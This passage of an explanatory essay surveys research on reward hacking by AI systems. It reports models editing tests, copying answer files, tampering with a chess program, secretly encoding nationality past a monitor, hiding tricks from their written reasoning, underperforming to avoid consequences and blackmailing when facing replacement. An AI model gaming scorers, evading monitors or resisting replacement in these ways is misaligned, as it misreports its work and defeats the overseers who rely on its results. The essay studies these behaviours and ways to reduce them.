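| Reward, or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went with reward in training, or are useful for most goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Estimates for a single goal differ most on reward, apart from those for the written specification, which are spread rather differently. Kokotajlo gives reward ten times the probability that Thomas does. The main argument for it is that a system with any other goal will sometimes score less than it could, and training will then push it closer to pursuing the score. But such conflicts may be rare in training, and the number of training steps is finite. Developers could also set traps that offer a high reward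 for something plainly forbidden, to see whether the system is pursuing reward.

A small experiment illustrates the fifth row. Researchers trained a network to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. It had apparently learned to go to the top right first and then look for cheese. In training, this goal earned the same reward as simply finding the cheese, so the outcome depended on which goal was easier for the network to learn. Kokotajlo says predicting this outcome is more an art than a science.

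All three forecasters put at least 80% on what Kokotajlo calls an if-else compromise, in which a system pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in the rest. Such a hospital network might obey an explicit ban on editing records and otherwise do whatever lowers the recorded average. It would not delete a patient's arrival time, but it might still change when the clock starts if the ban did not clearly cover that. The forecasters were making informed guesses about an imaginary system, so their probabilities show how much people who have studied the question disagree, not how often each outcome occurs.

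### Models that reason about how they are graded

In March 2026, OpenAI published evidence from a real training run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. They examined versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from part of its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before it had any safety training, and used another model to flag metagaming in the written reasoning.

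On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of the training contained no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, but metagaming more broadly rose on both kinds of test. The model also talked more about "reward" and searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

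Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked some simpler explanations. In one task, metagaming rose while reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning could not explain the increase. In another, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. It talked more about being evaluated as training went on in this version, but not in one where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The model did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from test ones when asked afterwards. This suggests that training changed how readily the model reasoned about being tested more than how well it could detect a test.

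These results weaken the idea that training only builds habits aimed at the task. Reinforcement learning made explicit reasoning about the score more common, as Turner's revised view allows, but this does not show that the score had become the model's goal. Turner points out that a model may write "to get a higher reward" as a loose way of saying "to do well", because it has read that AIs talk this way, or because reward would serve some other aim. The model's actions do not settle the question either. On the survey task the study examined most closely, misaligned actions fluctuated with no clear overall change, and metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare.

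Later training, including alignment training, had mixed effects on the released version of o3:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Underperforming to avoid a consequence | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

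The apparent success in the log test has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or to stop writing down its reasoning about the grader. OpenAI was still trying to determine which. In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with the coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. These rates are not comparable because they come from different models, and they include only reasoning that the models put into words.

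### Developers who keep the best-scoring design

Developers also choose between whole systems, and this choice happens outside the network and its training procedure. In *AI: requirements for pernicious policies*, Armstrong thought people might end up testing policies themselves in this way. None of the systems has to predict that its policy would score well, because the developers find out by trying it.

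Suppose that 78% of the networks the hospital could train would propose triage, 20% would use the clock trick in a way that the managers' inspection catches, and 2% would use it in a way that the inspection misses. After the managers discard the networks that fail inspection, 2.5% of the rest use the hidden trick. If the managers collect 20 networks that pass and keep the one with the lowest recorded average, they end up with a hidden clock trick about 40% of the time, because choosing by S favours the networks that the inspection missed.

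Ngo and colleagues describe the same danger within training, where penalising the misbehaviour that people notice can reward subtler misbehaviour. They mention an experiment in which digital organisms (small programs that reproduce and mutate) evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during tests and resume it afterwards. The organisms that survived were the ones that behaved differently under test, and none of them needed a plan to deceive the experimenters.

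OpenAI raises a similar concern about its own practice. When developers catch a model misbehaving in use, they may turn the case into a new test and improve later models' scores on it. This could keep selecting for models that behave well only when they expect to be watched. OpenAI says it has become much more cautious about fitting models to such tests, but still thinks they are worth running. The remedy is to keep some tests out of the selection, so that developers can still use them to see what the selection has favoured.

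### Training on approval instead of later results

Developers can also change what the first selection rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose doing this for reward hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it, so it can strengthen a harmless-looking first step because of what that step makes possible. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. In slightly simplified notation, the quantity that training raises for an action a in situation s changes as follows:

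Ordinary training: r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Suppose the hospital's network can begin by training nurses for telephone triage or by installing check-in software that lets staff decide when the clock starts. Neither step saves any minutes by itself. Training the nurses leads to a later saving of 25 minutes, while the software leads to a saving of 55 once the network uses it to delay the clock. Ordinary training therefore favours the software. Under MONA, a manager forecasts a saving of 25 minutes for the nurses and perhaps 3 for the software, which seems to do little, so training favours the nurses. This works even if the manager doesn't detect the trick, as long as they see no great benefit in its first step.

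Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to influence later states and rewards. They tested it in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced the higher measured reward, but MONA produced code that did much better on separate high-quality tests.

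In the second setting, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor looked for references to the applicant's nationality, which affected how the loans performed. Ordinary training taught the model to secretly encode the nationality in its notes and use it in the decision. In the third, an agent in a simple grid world learned to block a camera so it could collect credit twice. MONA prevented both hacks. All three settings are deliberately simple, and the two with language models have only two steps, so the results show that MONA can work but not how well it would work on long, realistic tasks.

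MONA does not stop a hack that takes a single step. If the check-in software is already installed, delaying the clock earns 55 minutes immediately, so training will reinforce the delay. The network can also earn more reward by making a proposal sound better to the overseer. MONA removes only the incentive that this stage of training would create, so a model that already tended to plan multi-step hacks, perhaps from earlier training, could still carry them out.

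The overseer's forecast also limits how good the system can become. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks from those systems were too limited to justify the possible loss of performance.

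The protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. If the manager sees the recorded average fall after the software arrives, and therefore raises the forecast from 3 minutes to 55, training favours the software again. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original contrast in the grid world and began testing learned approval signals. These take less human effort than human forecasts, but the more they learn from the results of the agent's actions, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

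## What language-model agents do when a shortcut to the score is available

Armstrong's fourth question is whether an AI would carry out a pernicious policy once it had found one. Researchers can test a version of this question on language-model agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. They give the agent a scored task, leave a way to get the score without doing the work, and count how often the agent uses it. The reported rates range from 0% to 100%, so an average would mean very little. Comparing runs that differ in only one condition, such as the instructions, is more useful.

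Most of the shortcuts are ways to fool a program that grades code. They waste a user's time more than they endanger anyone, but they still count as pernicious policies.

### When the model can tell that the shortcut is unwanted

Language models can usually tell what their designers want, unlike the program that rode a simulated bicycle in circles, but some take shortcuts anyway. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several that tried to get impossibly high scores on software development and AI research tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring. In one task, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had to write a fast program. Its program looked up the answer the scorer had already worked out and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

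On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged its shortcuts to be what the user wanted, so METR tried making the intention plainer in advance. It added various instructions to a task to speed up a training script, and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and most runs still began with a plan to take a shortcut. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 took a shortcut in 14 of 20 runs. These results fit the argument that a system can understand the intention and still select something else.

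METR suggests another possible reading, in which a model treats such tests as a game where finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. It also expects that o3 could tell the story about the scientists was contrived, so the model might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

An engineer who later repeated the training-script task found shortcuts in all ten of o3's runs. Clearer instructions did not help, and neither did rewriting the request as a casual message from a colleague. When the engineer added that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 took shortcuts in three runs out of ten. The hospital's planner likewise dropped the clock policy when the managers were likely to notice it. But ten runs are too few to show that o3 was responding to the threat to its score, and the warning may just have been a clearer rule.

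METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores. It knows of only one case in which a person took the kind of shortcut that the models took. People had easier ways to cheat, though, such as starting their clock late, which happened rarely.

### How much the instructions matter

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured the effect of instructions on tasks where honest success was impossible. They took programming problems from two existing test sets and altered the automatic tests so that at least one contradicted the written description. A program could then pass only by departing from the description. The researchers told the models to put the description first and not to change the tests, so a perfectly honest model would score zero.

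One study tested eight models and allowed up to ten submissions per problem. When one test had a wrong expected answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of problems from real software projects but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained ones. When the tests contradicted each other, it cheated on 54% of the software-project problems.

All of these figures come from strict prompts that the researchers wrote to discourage cheating. They also tested four prompts of varying strictness on the short problems with contradictory tests. With either of the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of problems. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. This cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the software projects, the wording mattered less. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus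 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Ambiguity may explain part of the difference. The loosest prompt asked the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so a model that passed the tests was obeying one of its instructions. But the next loosest prompt did not ask the model to pass the tests, and the rate stayed above 85%.

The strictest prompt also let the model stop. Zhong and colleagues tested this option separately on the software projects by letting models hand a faulty task to a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models skip or abandon impossible tasks, shortcuts fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI but stayed about the same or rose slightly for the others. The models whose rates fell sharply seem to have been taking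 shortcuts partly because every other option ended in failure.

Adding one sentence to a prompt can greatly change how often a model cheats. In 2025, another group of researchers adapted earlier experiments into four small scenarios. In one, a model has to beat a chess program far too strong for it but can access the files that run the game. When simply asked to win, o3 tampered with the game or tried to in 72% of runs. The rate rose to 76% when the prompt added "Please win at all costs" and fell to 12% when it added "Please don't cheat". For the older o1-preview, the rates were 16%, 41% and 0%. Three Claude models never tampered after the plain request, and only one did when told to win at all costs, in 4% of its runs.

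In another scenario, a simplified version of METR's training-script task, o3 proposed a shortcut in 98% of runs after the plain request. Asking it not to cheat made little difference. The only prompt that clearly lowered the rate was an instruction not to copy a reference solution. An instruction's success in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

Training is a harder test of instructions, because it may reward a model for disobeying them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four openly available models on 1,461 hard programming problems. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the model sees before each problem, described three tricks for making the test program report a pass without solving the problem. The researchers wrote five versions of this prompt. One asked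 the model to use the tricks whenever it could, a neutral one gave no view, and the strictest said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. All four models learned the tricks under all five versions, though the two versions that prohibited the tricks delayed and modestly reduced their use.

In that experiment, a second test program, which the tricks could not fool, showed that hardly any submissions solved their problems. A model that obeyed the ban would therefore have earned almost nothing for its answers, while using a trick once earned the full reward for a pass. The ban could make the model try the tricks less often at first, but training strengthened them whenever they appeared, as it did with the clock policy in the hospital's network.

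### Training that rewards results

o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests. METR treats the shortcuts as evidence of what the model had learned earlier, because its tasks probably resemble the exercises developers use in reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for a link between such training and shortcuts by comparing models before and after the training.

Several of the eight settings involve no programming. A customer service model could send its rating link only to friendly customers, and a sales model could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. In a data-entry task, one instruction file was empty, but the checking program accepted any answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen.

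The researchers tested four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the later model was the earlier one after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model took unintended actions more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The increase was smallest in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The developers had trained the models on many mathematics and coding problems, so the behaviour increased most in the settings closest to those that had been rewarded, but it also increased in the others.

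Some of the increase may reflect greater ability. The earlier models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, so they may have reached fewer shortcuts. Training may therefore have changed whether the models could find these policies as well as whether they chose them.

Increasing a model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison took more shortcuts at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates when they did not reason at all.

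*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, took shortcuts 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, took them 13.9% of the time, about 23 times as often. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, R1, a related model, took shortcuts only 56% more often than V3.

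The two comparisons used different tasks and different models, so they do not contradict each other. R1-Zero also lacked the training on examples that V3 received, which may explain some of the gap. Thaman therefore describes an association between reinforcement learning and shortcuts, without claiming to have isolated the cause.

Hu and colleagues can say more about the cause because they ran the training themselves. In a second experiment, they removed all mention of the tricks from the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the models on artificial documents about the testing software, which described the tricks and called their use misaligned. Reinforcement learning still led all four models to use the tricks, although one did so later and less often than the rest. Training on the score selected for the tricks even though the models had learned from the documents that developers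 objected to them.

### How easy the shortcut is to reach

On METR's general set of software tasks, o3 attempted a shortcut in 0.7% of runs. On its set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, and on one of these tasks o3 tried one in every run. METR thinks the main reason may be that o3 could read the entire scoring function in the research tasks. Seeing the function makes it easier to bypass and may also have given o3 the idea. But the research tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, either of which could have contributed.

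When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell to almost zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable problems. Performance on those problems recovered when the models could read the tests but not change them. This prevented the models from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's most common way of cheating, but they could still cheat in other ways.

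In Thaman's tasks, by contrast, an honest solution is always available. For example, an agent might have to extract certain records from a large log when a file containing the answer is in a nearby folder. The honest method takes about eight steps, but o3 copied the answer in two. Thaman tested 13 models and found that their rates of taking shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero.

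Thaman then put such files out of reach, protected the scoring code and added checks on each step. The average rate of shortcut use fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models could generally do the work without the shortcuts.

Agents took shortcuts more often when the honest solution was harder. Thaman enlarged the data, tightened the time limits and added misleading files, but left the shortcuts as they were. A successful honest solution then took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The rate of shortcuts rose for all 13 models, including o3, which went from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had taken no shortcuts on the standard tasks, took them 1.8% and 1.2% of the time. Rates also jumped at the fifth step of a series of linked tasks, the first step whose result the agent could not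 check.

The direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact rates. Each model attempted only 40 separate task instances and 35 linked series, and Thaman warns against ranking models whose rates are close. Some of the lowest figures are also hard to interpret. For example, DeepSeek-V3's rate on one family of tasks is 0.4%, but a single shortcut in a sample of the size described would produce a higher rate.

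An agent can also learn a shortcut from another agent's work. Hu and colleagues showed passing programs from models that had learned the tricks to models that had not. After seeing three such programs, all from one source and written for other problems, Claude Opus 4.7 used a trick in 51.5% of its own programs. After seeing ten, it did so in 84.9%. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% in both cases. But after ten examples, when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the error report, it went on to use a trick in about a quarter of cases, which a test limited to first attempts would have missed.

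*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) left agents few workable shortcuts. Its 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, had time limits of 4 to 18 hours. A separate system scored the finished work on hidden cases with its own copy of the checking code, so agents gained nothing by altering theirs. While preparing each task, the researchers also looked for weaknesses by instructing agents to raise the score without doing the engineering.

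Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. Reviewers found an attempted exploit in 38 of the 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Ten of these attempts copied worked examples in a computer-aided design task. They are the least clear-cut kind of exploit, and excluding them lowers the rate to 1.0%. Tampering with the scorer never raised a score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, with attempts in 11 of its 208 trials, seven of them on a single task. The two lowest-scoring models also had high rates, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored poorly, and the reviewers counted no attempts in its trials.

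The gap between S and V was sizable even though agents made few attempts to cheat. On the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could make the comparison, finished work scored an average of 18 points higher on the practice cases than on the hidden ones. Some hidden cases differed from the practice cases by design, but agents also tuned their work to the cases they could see. In a database program, for instance, Argon added shortcuts that relied on quirks of the practice data. When asked to predict their hidden scores, the models overestimated them by 21 points on average.

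### Why the rates differ so much

The main test beds differ in whether honest work can succeed and in how much of the scoring an agent can see or change.

| Test | Can honest work score well? | Access to the scoring | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, software projects with one wrong test | No | Agent can see and edit the tests | 76% (GPT-5) |
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems with one wrong test | No | Agent can see the tests | 2.9% (GPT-5) |
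| METR, AI research tasks | Yes | Agent can read the whole scoring function | About 30% (o3) |
| METR, general software tasks | Yes | Scoring is less visible | 0.7% (o3) |
| Thaman, standard tasks | Yes | Some scoring files are within reach | 0% to 13.9% (13 models) |
| Thaman, protected tasks | Yes | Most scoring files are out of reach | 0.8% (average) |
| Cole and colleagues | Yes | Separate scorer with hidden cases | 1.3% (14 models) |

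GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on tasks it could not pass honestly. That rate does not predict how often it would cheat in ordinary programming, where an honest solution usually exists. Cole and colleagues' agents could nearly always improve their scores through more engineering and had little to gain from attacking the scorer.

Differences between models cannot explain the whole range, because o3's rate alone runs from 0.7% on METR's general tasks to 100% on one of METR's AI research tasks. But part of the range may come from newer models behaving better. Most of the models in the early studies date from 2025, while Cole and colleagues tested models from late 2026. No study ran the same models on both kinds of task, so we can't separate improvements in training from the effect of a better-protected scorer.

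The studies also count different things. Zhong and colleagues count only shortcuts that succeed. Cole and colleagues include failed attempts, which raises their figure, but they count an attempt only if the agent's commands show what it was trying to do, which lowers it. They exclude 11 borderline cases. METR includes runs in which o3 tried to read answers that did not exist. It counts them because the attempt looked like a habit from training, but acknowledges that they might not be cheating.

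A low rate also doesn't show whether a model failed to find a shortcut or found one and didn't take it. The overall rate would be 1.3% if agents noticed a workable shortcut in 2% of trials and took it in 65% of those trials, or if they noticed one in 65% of trials and took it in 2% of those. Armstrong's fourth question concerns only how often agents take a shortcut they have noticed, so the answer would be 65% in the first case and 2% in the second.

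In the chess scenario, researchers recorded runs in which a model planned or hinted at tampering but did not attempt it. When told to win at all costs, Claude Opus 4 did this in 27% of runs and never tampered. When told not to cheat, o3 did this in 24% of runs and tampered in another 12%. Such restraint is direct evidence that a model can find a shortcut without selecting it, although a hint that tampering might be possible is weaker evidence than a complete plan.

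Anthropic's 2025 tests of "agentic misalignment" involved a different cause of harm. Models worked as agents in simulated companies, and some resorted to blackmail when the company's plans conflicted with the goal in their instructions or when the company was about to replace them. The harm came from a conflict between goals, not from a faulty score that ranked blackmail above honest work, so the rates from those tests cannot be used to estimate how often a model will exploit a bad measure.

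### What a model's stated reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can show whether the reasoning included a shortcut. METR built an automatic classifier for reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3, including the reasoning OpenAI normally keeps private. METR then read a selection of the results and found that the flagged cases did contain such reasoning, which closely matched the strategy o3 described in its visible output.

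Thaman found an explicit reason for the shortcut in 72% of cases among models that show their reasoning. The reasoning usually presented the shortcut as more efficient. In one case, the reasoning was that looking in a nearby folder would be quicker than searching hundreds of megabytes of logs. This suggests that a model may select a shortcut without classifying it as cheating at the time, even if it would classify it that way when asked. The other 28% of cases contained no explicit reason, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed them.

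After o3 had written its plan, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 said no ten times out of ten. These answers show that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked, but not that it had recognised it while choosing the plan. If training had made the shortcut a habit, o3 might have evaluated it only when METR asked.

Written reasoning can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues used another model to compare their trained models' written reasoning with the code the models submitted. When the prompt invited the tricks, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B described the trick it was using in 98% of cases. This fell to 2% with the neutral prompt and 0.7% with a plain prohibition, and the model usually wrote as though it were solving the problem normally. A monitor reading that reasoning would have missed almost all of its tricks. Gemma-3-12B, trained under the same prohibition, still described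 the trick in 88.6% of cases, so a monitor would have caught most of them.

A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, often disguised the tricks as something legitimate. When the researchers tested whether it had forgotten what the tricks were, it still identified them as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions. But when asked about its own use of a trick, it tended to claim that the trick prevented reward hacking, especially after training under the strictest prohibition.

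In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Changing the conditions a model works under gives better evidence of what its choices depend on than reading its explanations. GPT-5 cheated much less when it could hand a faulty task to a person, so the lack of an honest option had contributed to its cheating, whatever reasons it gave. This method has limits, because a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw models mention that they might be in a test, but the researchers could read only part of most models' reasoning. OpenAI's study of metagaming could not establish whether one model had stopped reasoning about its grader or had only stopped writing about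 it.

Cole and colleagues do not rely on such explanations. They count an exploit only if the agent's commands show its purpose, and they never require a written admission, because models differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal. This makes the counts fairer across models but does not settle the deeper motives, since a program that returns a stored answer looks the same whether the model wrote it out of habit or because it was pursuing the score.
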